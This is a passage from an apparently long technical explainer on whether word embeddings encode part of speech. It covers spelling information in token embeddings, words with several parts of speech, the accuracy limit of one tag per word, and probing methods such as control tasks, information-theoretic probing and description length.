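Most of the original 0.30 is thus shared with frequency. The correlation between embedding distance and frequency distance falls much less, from 0.40 to 0.30, when we control for part of speech. If part-of-speech distance and frequency distance had correlated at 0.75 instead of 0.50, the partial correlation for part of speech would have been zero.

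The 0.13 could overstate or understate the grammatical effect. It could be too high because the formula removes only a straight-line relationship, so if frequency affects embeddings in a more complicated way, some of its influence remains. It could be too low because function words are frequent partly due to their grammatical role, since almost every sentence needs some of them. Subtracting the effect of frequency therefore also removes the part of the grammatical difference that coincides with it. Running the analysis on content words alone avoids much of this problem but can't show anything about function words.

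### Letters in token embeddings

Language models' embeddings contain information about spelling, even though the models receive token numbers rather than letters. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a small neural network for each letter of the alphabet to predict from a token's static embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half of the tokens in each test contained the letter, and no word had forms in both the training and test data.

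| Embeddings | Average F-score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 |
| GloVe (300 dimensions) | 67.6 |
| Random vectors (control for GPT-J) | 48.4 |

Part of speech could explain some of this. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a classifier that recognised adverbs could predict a "y" in each one and usually be right. The GPT-J classifier was most confident of a "y" in the tokens "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically".

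Kaushal and Mahowald therefore trained classifiers that received only grammatical and named-entity labels for each token. With labels from a standard tagger, the average score was 52.3, and the scores were highest for "s", "e" and "y". The average rose to 61.2 with label probabilities that another network had predicted from GPT-J's embeddings, though those probabilities may have carried other information from the embeddings. Grammar helps to predict some letters, but most of GPT-J's score of 93.7 must come from other information.

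Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that much of the spelling information in token embeddings comes from inconsistent tokenization. GPT's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but otherwise splits it into "d" and "ictionary", and it splits "dictionaries" after a space into "diction" and "aries". Spelling information would help a model relate these sequences. To test this, they trained word2vec vectors on text with some words split at random. Splitting 5% of words raised the average letter score from 63.2 to 66.0. At 50%, the score fell to 62.3, possibly because each token then occurred too rarely in their small corpus.

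In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tried the harder task of identifying the letter at each of a token's first five positions, using newer models. A small neural network trained on the static embeddings of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B or Qwen2.5 7B identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but it was less accurate at each later position. For Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, even the first letter was hard to identify. Llama 3 8B itself could spell out 94% of the tokens without error, so Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the later layers supply most of the spelling.

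These results tell us little about *-ing*, *-ed* or *-ly*, because the classifiers covered only the first five letters, counted from the start of the token. They do suggest that individual letters have a limited effect on clustering. The letters are stored in a way that a linear classifier could not extract, and k-means, which uses only straight-line distances, is unlikely to pick them up.

#### Spaces, capitals and number of characters

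Other surface properties are easier to detect. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, a blog post about a model with a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, reports that a simple linear regression recovers the number of characters in a token from its embedding. Function words are short and *-ly* adverbs are long, so character count should be a control too. The post also lists "begins with a space" as a strongly represented property. Liu and colleagues plotted the first two components of Llama 3.1 8B's output table and found that tokens with and without a leading space form two separate arms. The two versions of "red" and of "house", for example, lie on different arms.

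A cluster of capitalised tokens can look like a grammatical class because English capitalises proper nouns. It will contain many names, but also "However" and "The", which are capitalised because they begin sentences. Restricting a test to lower-case tokens with a leading space removes differences in capitalisation and spacing, but leaves out most proper nouns.

### What shared endings show

One possible explanation for RoBERTa's clusters of words ending in *-ing*, *-ed* and *-ly* is that the embeddings group words by spelling. These groups resemble grammatical classes because English endings often go with a part of speech. A model can learn similarities in spelling from inconsistent tokenization, and FastText can learn them more directly from the letters themselves.

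On the second reading, the endings are legitimate grammatical evidence, because linguists use endings to define parts of speech. A model can also group words in *-ing* without any information about letters, because words like "walking" and "eating" both follow "is" and "was". The words in such a group have the same ending because they have the same grammatical role.

Words with misleading endings could help show whether embeddings group by spelling or by part of speech. "Friendly" ends like an adverb but is an adjective, and "ceiling" ends like a verb form but is a noun. The table lists possible comparisons in which neither candidate is close in meaning to the word being tested.

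| Word | Nearer to this word if spelling matters more | Nearer to this word if grammar matters more |
|---|---|---|
| friendly | rapidly | narrow |
| ceiling | arriving | engine |
| sacred | invited | empty |
| brought | drought | painted |

A real test would need many such words, with the two candidates in each row matched in frequency and number of characters. We could also train a classifier to separate adverbs in *-ly* from adjectives without that ending, then test it on "friendly" and "soon". If it labels "friendly" an adverb and "soon" an adjective, it has learned the ending. If it gets both right, the embeddings contain information about adverbs that the ending doesn't provide.

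## What happens to words that belong to more than one part of speech?

The words "run" and "walk" can each be a verb or a noun, as in "they run every morning" and "a long run". A static embedding represents both uses of a word with the same vector.

Many common words belong to more than one part of speech. In the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, Jurafsky and Martin count only 14% of the different words as having more than one tag, but those words make up 55% of the running text. "Back" has six tags, including noun ("in the back"), verb ("back the bill") and adverb ("back then"). The textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011) notes that almost any English noun, such as "flour", can also be a verb. The combinations of tags follow patterns. Many words are both nouns and verbs, but few are both determiners and verbs, and *Modelling the Lexicon in Unsupervised Part of Speech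 Induction* finds only 343 different sets of tags among the treebank's 49,206 words.

### Mixing two uses in one vector

Suppose that noun contexts alone would give a word the vector n = (1, 0), and verb contexts alone would give it v = (0, 1). If the word is a noun in a share p of its occurrences, and training simply averages the two, the result is

m = p × n + (1 − p) × v = (p, 1 − p)

Its cosine with the noun vector is p / √(p² + (1 − p)²), and its cosine with the verb vector is (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²).

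| Noun uses : verb uses | Cosine with n | Cosine with v | Length of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 70:30 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 90:10 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

A word that is a noun 70% of the time is therefore close to the words that are always nouns, and a clustering algorithm would probably group it with them. A word split evenly between two parts of speech lies halfway between their groups, so small differences determine which one it joins. Its vector is also shorter, which fits the earlier finding that "may" had the shortest vector among the names of the months.

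For real words, the noun vector n and the verb vector v may not be at right angles. The noun "run" and the verb "run", for example, share topics such as sport. If n and v point in similar directions, their mixture will be closer to both than it would be if they were at right angles.

### Do real vectors behave like averages?

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that a word's trained vector is roughly an average of vectors for its senses. If every occurrence of "tie" were labelled as a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act, and a separate vector were trained for each sense, the ordinary vector for "tie" would approximate the average of these sense vectors, weighted by how often each sense occurs. They prove this for a simplified model of text, in which a word's vector depends linearly on the average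 of the words around it. Averaging over all occurrences therefore gives the same result as averaging within each sense and then combining the senses by frequency.

To test this, they picked random pairs of words and replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia. The original words' vectors served as the sense vectors. With 10 pairs, the GloVe vectors for the invented words had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted averages. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the average cosine was still 0.77. A similar test with word2vec gave cosines of 0.86 to 0.92.

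They also tested real ambiguous words. They built a vector for each dictionary sense from its definition and example sentences, then measured how close the word's own vector was to the nearest combination of its sense vectors. The average cosine was 0.73 for skip-gram. For a word with three senses, a random 300-dimensional vector would reach only about 0.1.

This second test allows any weights, so it doesn't check whether they match the frequencies of the senses. Neither test singles out part of speech, since two random words are often both nouns. The simplified model also ignores word order, which much of grammar depends on, and Arora and colleagues suspect that grammar accounts for some of the co-occurrences their model can't explain.

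The mathematics of skip-gram gives another reason to treat the average as an approximation. Skip-gram is trained to approximate the PMI of a word and a context, which is a logarithm. Suppose a context occurs with a word's noun uses 10 times as often as chance would predict, and with its verb uses 0.1 times as often. If the word is used equally as a noun and a verb, the combined ratio is 5.05, whose natural logarithm is 1.62, whereas the average of the two separate logarithms is 0. The word therefore keeps most of its noun uses' association with the context, which averaging would reduce to zero.

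### Separate vectors for each use

Xue and colleagues gave each word a separate vector for each part of speech and measured what improved. They took the English Wikipedia of November 2025 and, like Kutuzov and colleagues, attached tags to the words' dictionary forms, so that "run" became "run_VERB" or "run_NOUN". They extracted nine corpora from this text.

| Words kept | Size (millions of words) |
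|---|---|
| All, without tags | 2,460 |
| All, with tags | 2,460 |
| Verbs | 402 |
| Verbs and adverbs | 475 |
| Verbs and as many random words | 475 |
| Nouns | 1,077 |
| Nouns and adjectives | 1,274 |
| Nouns and as many random words | 1,274 |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 270 |

They trained skip-gram on each corpus with windows of one and five words and with 50, 100, 200 and 300 dimensions, and averaged three runs of each setting. They scored the vectors on lists of word pairs by correlating the pairs' cosines with human similarity ratings. Their main list for verbs, SimVerb-3500, has 3,500 pairs.

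Tags raised the SimVerb-3500 score by 0.016 to 0.033, depending on the settings. With 100 dimensions and a window of one word, for example, it rose from 0.270 to 0.303. Adjective scores rose by 0.006 to 0.059. Nouns gained much less. On the main noun list, tagged and untagged vectors never differed by more than 0.007, and the other noun lists gave mixed results. Perhaps noun uses already dominate the shared vectors of most nouns, as in the 70:30 mixture. Xue and colleagues did no significance tests, but the verb gain appeared at both window sizes and all four numbers of dimensions.

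Separating a verb from its own noun uses can't explain all of the gain. In the least ambiguous third of the SimVerb-3500 pairs, both words are verbs in at least 86% of their occurrences, but these pairs still gained 0.015 to 0.027 with 100 dimensions. The tags also split the context words, so a verb near "run_NOUN" no longer has the same neighbour as a verb near "run_VERB". That could help even a word that is always a verb.

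Xue and colleagues then merged each word's separate vectors again by averaging them in proportion to their counts. With 100 dimensions and a window of one word, the merged vectors kept only 0.008 of the 0.033 gain. With 300 dimensions, they scored 0.337, close to the 0.341 of ordinary untagged vectors and well below the 0.371 of separate ones. We would expect this if an ordinary vector is roughly a weighted average of its word's uses. However, on MEN, a list of 3,000 pairs with mixed parts of speech, the merged vectors scored 0.014 to 0.020 below the untagged ones.

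The smaller corpora were used to test which neighbouring words improve the embeddings for a part of speech. With 100 dimensions, adding adverbs to the verbs raised the SimVerb-3500 score by 0.032 to 0.039 more than adding random words from the same lines. Adding adjectives to the nouns raised the score on the main noun list by only 0.002 to 0.005 more than adding random words did. These gains aren't fully comparable because a line of verbs had about five words and a line of nouns about 13, so the added words changed the verbs' contexts more.

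#### Separate directions for each class

Xue and colleagues also divided the tagged vectors into verbs, nouns, proper nouns, adjectives, adverbs and other words, and found the 100 leading principal components of each class. They measured the overlap between these sets of directions on a scale where 1 means identical and two random sets average 0.33. Different classes overlapped by 0.22 to 0.50, while random halves of the same class overlapped by 0.55 to 0.65, so each class has some directions of its own. Proper nouns were by far the most distinct, and verbs, adjectives and adverbs were closest to one another.

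Shortening the vectors from 300 to 100 numbers lowered scores less when each part of speech had its own components than when all words shared one set. With a window of one word, verbs scored 0.339 on SimVerb-3500 with separate components and 0.289 with shared ones. Adjectives scored 0.517 and 0.395, and nouns scored 0.431 and 0.374. For nouns, most of the advantage of separate components disappeared when Xue and colleagues stopped weighting words by frequency.

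The classes also differed in how many components it took to cover 90% of their variation. Among words with at least 100,000 occurrences, it took 130 to 134 for nouns, 111 or 112 for verbs, and only 54 or 55 for the "other words", which include most function words. Among words with 100 to 1,000 occurrences, the classes hardly differed.

Separate components weakened the links between classes. Xue and colleagues tested this by using each verb's vector to search for a noun derived from that verb, such as "decision" for "decide". The score is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct noun, averaged over all verbs. The score was 0.479 for the full vectors, 0.401 with 100 shared components and 0.245 with 100 separate ones. The full vectors thus contain strong similarities between verbs and nouns, which would help explain why k-means puts words such as "writing", "email" and "write" in the same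 cluster.

### The best single label for each word

Suppose a classifier receives only a word's static embedding and has to label every occurrence of the word in a text. Its input is the same each time, so its label is too. The most accurate choice is the word's commonest tag, which limits accuracy on the whole text to

Σ p(w) × max p(t | w)

Here p(w) is the share of word occurrences in the text that are w, p(t | w) is the share of w's occurrences that have tag t, and the sum runs over all words. A longer vector or a better classifier can't raise this limit, because the input is the same for every occurrence of a word.

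In *Unsupervised Instance-Based Part of Speech Induction Using Probable Substitutes*, Yatbaz, Sert and Yuret (2014) give the example of "offer", which appears in the treebank 399 times as a noun and 139 times as a verb. Labeling every occurrence a noun is right 74% of the time, while assigning the two labels at random in the same proportions would be right only 62% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues calculated that this limit is 94.6% for the whole treebank. In *Simple Type-Level Unsupervised POS Tagging*, Lee, Haghighi and Barzilay (2010) found limits between 93.3% and 96.6% in six other languages. These figures use tag counts from the text being scored. For new text, the counts have to come from other text, which may not contain every word. Jurafsky and Martin report that always guessing each word's most common tag is about 92% accurate on new Wall Street Journal text. Taggers that use context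 reach about 97%, as do people.

Guessing works this well because most ambiguous words have one dominant tag. "A" can name a letter, but it is nearly always a determiner. Yatbaz and colleagues report that 46% of the treebank's running text consists of words that always have the same tag. If the overall limit is 94.6%, the remaining words must have their most common tag in about 90% of their occurrences.

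Systems that learn parts of speech from unlabelled text have therefore lost little by giving each word a single tag. *Controlling Complexity in Part-of-Speech Induction* (2014) calls this assumption "clearly wrong" but says that methods based on it perform competitively across many languages. In *Modelling the Lexicon in Unsupervised Part of Speech Induction*, the best systems with and without the one-tag restriction both reached a many-to-one accuracy of 77.5%.

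Yatbaz and colleagues clustered each occurrence of a word separately. They used the nearby words to find likely substitutes for each occurrence, much as Harris had grouped words that could replace each other. They then combined the substitutes' vectors with the word's own vector and ran k-means. This method was much more accurate than a similar system with one vector per word on highly ambiguous words, but its overall accuracy was 79.5%, against 80.2% for the other system. Highly ambiguous words hardly affect the total because only 15% of the text consists of words whose tag is as uncertain as a choice between more than 1.5 equally likely tags. By the same measure, "offer" has about two.

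### Scoring ambiguous words

A test of clustering needs a rule for words with more than one part of speech, and the rule can change the result considerably. Suppose an algorithm puts "dog", "idea", "kitchen", "offer" and "walk" in a noun group, and "eat", "bring", "know", "run" and "drink" in a verb group. Suppose also that each word occurs 100 times in a text. "Offer" is a noun 70 times, "walk" is a verb 60 times, "run" is a verb 80 times, and "drink" is a verb 60 times. The other six words have only one part of speech.

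| Scoring rule | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only each word's commonest tag | 9 of 10 words | 90% |
| Accept any tag the word takes | 10 of 10 words | 100% |
| Drop ambiguous words | 6 of 6 words | 100% |
| Score every occurrence | 850 of 1,000 occurrences | 85% |

With one label per word, the best possible score on occurrences is 87%, and the grouping nearly reaches it. One of the scores Lee and colleagues report uses the most-common-tag rule, which counts "walk" as an error even though 40 of its 100 occurrences are nouns.

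Accepting any of a word's tags is the most lenient rule, and the score would still be 100% if the algorithm had assigned the four ambiguous words by coin toss. Papadimitriou and Prince use a version of this rule, counting a word as every part of speech it takes at least five times in their treebank. Under their rule, "run" could share a class with both "dog" and "eat", so a vector for "run" that lies between nouns and verbs would raise their correlation. Under the most-common-tag rule, only closeness to the verbs would raise it.

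Dropping ambiguous words gives a cleaner test of the remaining words but leaves out the hard cases, which in English include many of the most common words. Four of Xue and colleagues' noun lists keep only words that are nouns in at least 90% of their occurrences. Those words had few non-noun uses for tags to separate, which may be one reason nouns gained less than verbs. But the main noun list had no such filter, and it didn't gain either.

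### Are intermediate vectors mistakes?

On one view of grammar, word classes have no sharp boundaries, so a vector between two classes may be correct. In "the requested information", for example, "requested" stands before a noun as an adjective would, but it is also a form of the verb "request". *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model* reports that the Wall Street Journal corpus tags such participles sometimes as verbs and sometimes as adjectives, with no difference in sentence structure. If the boundary is blurred, it is a mistake to require a single label. Some of the classifier's apparent errors on the British National Corpus, such as its label for "intertwine", could be defended in the same way.

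The usual reply is that each occurrence still has a definite category. In "a long walk", the word follows an article and adjective and could be made plural. In "they walk home", it has a subject and could be put in the past tense. A vector between the noun and verb classes may accurately summarise how often "walk" has each use, but it doesn't describe any single use. One can extend this reply to participles by treating the inconsistent tags as annotators' errors, as *A Flexible POS tagger Using an Automatically Acquired Language Model* does. This is less convincing than it is for "walk", because the sentence structure gives no reason to prefer one tag over the other.

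Static embeddings can't settle the disagreement. A word that is clearly a noun in half its uses and clearly a verb in the other half could have the same vector as a word that is halfway between the two classes in every use. Separate vectors for each occurrence could distinguish these words, since the first word's vectors should form two groups and the second word's should lie between those groups.

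The noun and verb uses of a word can differ in meaning slightly or completely, which complicates the comparison. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) places such words on a spectrum, from those with unrelated senses to those that use one sense flexibly. *Word class flexibility* (2020) measured these differences across languages with contextual representations. In English, turning a noun into a verb tends to change its meaning more than turning a verb into a noun does. Separate vectors for "run_NOUN" and "run_VERB" therefore separate senses as well as grammatical uses, so some of the gain that Xue and colleagues found for verbs may come from separating meanings.

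### How context separates the uses

The blog post *Untangling homonym representations in BERT, Part 2* (2021) traced the representation of the word "pack" through the language model BERT. Its author sorted lines from film and television subtitles into noun uses ("a pack of wild dogs") and verb uses ("to pack one's bags"), then trained a linear classifier on half of the lines and tested how well it separated the uses in the other half. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen noun use and verb use in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

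The classifier scored 0.5 when it received only BERT's input for "pack" (the static embedding plus the position vector), and 1 when it also received the input vectors of the words on either side. After BERT's first layer, the vector for "pack" alone was enough for nearly perfect separation.

The uses were easier to separate with a trained classifier than to cluster by distance. When the author compared distances between occurrences, the input vectors again scored about 0.5, and adding the neighbouring words raised this only to a little above 0.6. The score was higher after the first two layers and then stayed about the same. The results were similar for "stalk", "stem", "box" and "cuff".

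## What does it show if a trained classifier can read part of speech from an embedding?

Kutuzov and colleagues trained a classifier that identified part of speech from tagged word2vec vectors with 98% accuracy, although k-means recovered the parts of speech poorly from the same vectors. A result like this can mean that noun vectors differ systematically from verb vectors, or that the classifier has memorised which words are nouns. Much of the research on probes since 2019 has been about telling these two explanations apart.

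### How a linear probe works

A linear probe has a list of weights aₜ for each tag t, one weight for each entry of the vector, and a constant bₜ. For a word with vector v, the tag's score is

score of t = aₜ · v + bₜ

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the probe chooses the most probable tag. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the correct tags more probable, but does not change the vectors.

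With only two tags, we can subtract one set of weights from the other and classify each word by the sign of a single score. In the invented example of medical and cooking words, the nouns are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the verbs are at (0, 1) and (10, 1). The weights (0, −1) and the constant 0.5 give every noun a score of 0.5 and every verb a score of −0.5. The first entry, which encodes topic, has a weight of 0, so the result would be the same if the topics were 1,000 apart. K-means has no such weights, so it can't exclude the topic entry. On real vectors, the probe can spread its weights over all the entries.

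The same flexibility lets a linear probe find meaningless directions. A straight line can divide three points in a plane into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. Likewise, a linear probe on vectors with 300 entries can fit any division of 301 words into two groups, unless the vectors all lie in one hyperplane, which random vectors almost never do. A perfect score on the training words is therefore weak evidence about the vectors, and the probe has to be tested on other data.

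### Testing on new words

Researchers usually train a probe on some sentences and test it on others. This split is a better test of contextual representations than of static embeddings. If "pack" appears in both sets, BERT's layers compute a new vector for it in each test sentence, but its static embedding is the same one the probe was trained on.

An accuracy of around 90% from static embeddings is hard to interpret if the test words were also training words. In that case, a lookup table of each word's most common tag also does well, with Jurafsky and Martin giving a figure of 92%. A probe with enough capacity to memorise a random vector for each word could do about as well.

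The remedy is to split the data by word, so that all occurrences of "dog" are in either the training set or the test set. It is safer to keep "dogs" and "Dog" in the same set too, as Milička and colleagues did with the forms of each lemma and He and colleagues did with spelling variants. A probe trained on random vectors could then only guess, because the random vector for "cat" is unrelated to the one for "dog". If a probe trained on "dog" labels "cat" correctly, the two vectors must have something in common. The 0.91 that Kutuzov and colleagues reported for rarer words is evidence of this kind.

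Splitting the training and test data by word works better for nouns than for determiners, because English has so few determiners that holding out "the" and "this" leaves the probe with hardly any examples to learn from. The split also doesn't remove the effects of frequency and spelling.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the Penn Treebank one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags drawn proportionally more often. If "dog" got the preposition tag, it kept that tag everywhere. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

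They tested the probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo first builds a static vector for each word from its letters, then passes the vectors through two layers that add information from the rest of the sentence. The results below are for the first of these layers, not for the static vectors.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
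| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units predicts random labels almost as accurately as real tags, so much of its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags could come from memorisation. The linear probe does just as well on the real tags with much less capacity to memorise. Ten directions are enough to reach 97.0%, which suggests that ELMo's vectors arrange the parts of speech in a simple way. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

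Selectivity doesn't measure what share of the correct answers came from memory. A linear probe that can memorise random labels for 71.2% of the test words didn't necessarily memorise the real tags, since a general rule may have been easier to learn. The control score is better treated as a warning that the probe can memorise labels.

The random-label task also shows why splitting the data by word matters. Hewitt and Liang note that the highest possible control accuracy is the share of test occurrences whose words were in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. If no word is in both sets, the classifier can only guess. High control accuracy therefore suggests that the training and test data share most of their words.

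#### ELMo's layers against a baseline

Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two contextual layers with a baseline in which an untrained network processed ELMo's static vectors. Each control score here is the linear probe's reported accuracy minus its reported selectivity.

| Vectors | Real tags (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors passed through an untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
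| First contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes predict part of speech barely more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the baseline. But they are about ten points less accurate at predicting random labels from the second layer, because it is harder to tell which word a vector belongs to. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the baseline rely more on word identity, while probes on the second layer must use something the model has learned about the word's role.

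The baseline tests more than static embeddings, because even a network with random weights mixes in information from neighbouring words, which the probe can learn to use. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this effect on other texts, using a probe with two hidden layers. Accuracy was 91.3% for ELMo's static vectors, 95.7% after randomly weighted layers had mixed in the context, and 97.8% for the trained first layer. Giving the probe information from neighbouring words therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

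#### Does the control measure only the probe?

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found that a probe's accuracy on random labels depends partly on the vectors. A linear probe predicted random labels with 48.75% accuracy from a trained GPT-2 and 35.76% from a copy with random weights. Trained vectors apparently make words easier to recognise. This result conflicts with the argument for control tasks, which assumes that random labels test only the probe because no vector can encode labels made up afterwards.

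They also tried a method with no separate classifier, training 200 vectors placed in front of the sentence to make GPT-2 produce the tag itself. This method had the worst selectivity of those they tested, with 94.28% accuracy on real tags and 74.48% on random labels. With the randomly weighted GPT-2, though, it was only 13.14% accurate on real tags, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.84%. The methods therefore ranked in opposite orders under the two standard controls, random labels and random weights. This makes selectivity scores hard to compare across models. All of these tests used GPT-2's later layers.

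### Is memorisation a flaw?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalising memorisation at all in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Knowing a language involves memorising a vast number of words and how to use them, so it seems odd to prefer probes that are bad at memorising. They also argue that the random-label task is unlike language, where "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The task gives each word the same label everywhere, so the ideal probe is a lookup table.

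They propose measuring information instead. Write H(T) for the uncertainty about a word's tag, in bits, before seeing its vector, and H(T | R) for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that the vector R gives about the tag T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. If q is the probability the probe assigns to the correct tag, the average of −log₂ q over many words is at least H(T | R), apart from sampling error. A better probe lowers this bound towards the true value. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large, and asking whether the vectors contain the grammar or the probe has learned it poses a false choice.

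#### A theorem about information

Pimentel and colleagues then prove something awkward for the whole enterprise. Processing data can't add information about a tag. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors contain at most as much information about the tag as the sentence does. Suppose also that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different occurrences, which is very likely because the number of possible vectors is so large. Someone with unlimited resources could then work backwards from the vectors to the sentence, so no information has been lost:

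I(T; sentence) ≥ I(T; vectors) ≥ I(T; sentence recovered from vectors) = I(T; sentence)

The first and last terms are identical, so all the terms are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text itself, so a perfect probe would show us facts about English but nothing about BERT.

The same reasoning applies to static embeddings, with the word in place of the sentence. If every word has a different vector, the vector identifies the word and so contains all the information about its tag that the word alone provides. This is as true of a table of random numbers as it is of word2vec, so in this sense training an embedding table adds no information about parts of speech.

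Training changes how easily a probe can extract part of speech from embeddings. With random embeddings, a probe must learn each word's tag separately, whereas with trained ones it can learn a rule from some words and apply it to others. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and argue that the field needs a rigorous definition of it, though they don't attempt one.

Memorisation is a serious problem for the claim that embeddings *group* words by part of speech, because a memorising probe would get the same score from vectors with no grouping. It is legitimate in a study of how far a word determines its own part of speech.

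#### Measurements in bits

Pimentel and colleagues measured how much context adds by comparing three kinds of vector in 11 languages. The first kind was static embeddings from fastText, the second was contextual representations from multilingual BERT, and the third initially carried no information except the word's identity. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the best. The English results show how much uncertainty about part of speech remained, in bits.

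| What the probe receives | Part of speech | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.61 | 4.48 |
| Word identity only | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| fastText vector (static) | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| BERT vector (contextual) | 0.23 | 0.45 |

FastText's static embeddings reduce the uncertainty about part of speech by 89%, from 3.61 bits (equivalent to a choice between about 12 equally likely tags) to 0.39 bits (a choice between 1.3). BERT reduces it by 94%. But word identity alone reduces it by 82%, to 0.64 bits, and a probe can use word identity only by memorising. FastText's contribution is therefore the further drop from 0.64 to 0.39 bits. Some of that drop must come from words that were rare or absent in the training text, where memorising doesn't help. Spelling may also account for some of it, because FastText builds its vectors partly from letters.

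The contribution was larger in some other languages. In Tamil, where the probe was trained on only about 6,300 tagged words, 1.57 bits remained with word identity and 0.47 with fastText. In Finnish, with about 163,000 words, the figures were 0.80 and 0.19. Both languages build words with many different endings, so a text contains many forms absent from the probe's training data, which makes similarities between vectors more useful.

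BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages. In Turkish, for example, it did worse, leaving 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, compared with 0.23 for fastText. The probes could not extract everything from BERT with the training data available, since BERT's vectors also identify the word and so can't contain less information about its part of speech than fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is a poor test of what a contextual model has learned, because words are not very ambiguous.

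#### Dependency labels

Static embeddings also remove 78% of the uncertainty about dependency labels, which describe links between words. But the probe received vectors for both the word and its head, the word it depends on. Annotators had already identified the head, so the probe only had to name the link.

The grammatical relation between two linked words is often easy to name. For example, "the" is almost certainly a determiner if it depends on "dog". But if "dog" depends on "chased", it could be the subject or the object, and neither word's static embedding changes with the role. Cases like this help explain why a full bit of uncertainty remains with fastText and less than half a bit with BERT.

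A trained model of the context helps a probe more in finding a word's head than in identifying its part of speech. In a separate test, Hewitt and Liang had a probe pick out each word's head from all the words in the sentence. The probe was right 79.9% of the time with vectors from the untrained-network baseline and 89.7% of the time with vectors from ELMo's first contextual layer. For part of speech, the accuracy gap between the same two sets of vectors was less than one point.

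### Description length

Voita and Titov offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a list of word vectors, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They can proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any compression. With 45 tags, each costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
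3. Alice uses the probe to compress the next block of tags. A tag to which the probe gives probability q costs −log₂ q bits, so a tag with a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits.
4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat step 3 with larger and larger blocks.

The description length is the total number of bits. It is short if the probe predicts well after training on only a little data. With real tags and well-organised vectors, a probe trained on "dog" and "cat" can give "noun" a high probability the first time "goat" appears. With random labels, each new word's label takes many bits to encode the first time the word appears, because the earlier words don't help predict it.

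Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and the Penn Treebank, using both real tags and random labels. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Description length, real tags (kilobits) | Description length, random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
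| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

The first row, a direct result for static embeddings, shows how misleading accuracy can be. The probe did better on random labels than on real tags, which gives a selectivity of −2.6. This is probably because a word's random label never varies, while the real tag of a word like "offer" does. The probe's 93.7% accuracy on real tags is close to the 94.6% limit that Zhou and colleagues calculated for giving each word a single tag.

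Measured by description length, real tags are easier to learn than random labels, which is a more sensible result. A second way of calculating description length, which includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gives the same ordering, with 163 kilobits for real tags and 267 for random labels. This method also prunes hidden units the probe doesn't need. On the static vectors, the pruned probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random labels. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the static vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

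ELMo's static vectors therefore have some regular relationship to part of speech, beyond identifying each word. But this regularity could come partly from spelling. ELMo builds these vectors from letters, and a probe that learned to recognise *-ing* and *-ly* would also shorten the code, because the method measures how simple the relationship is, whatever its source.

### Recent language models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, for inflection (a word's grammatical form), using data from six languages. The English data contain only nouns, verbs and adjectives, with eight labels such as plural, past and comparative. Each label belongs to one part of speech, so a probe that gets the inflection right has also identified the part of speech.

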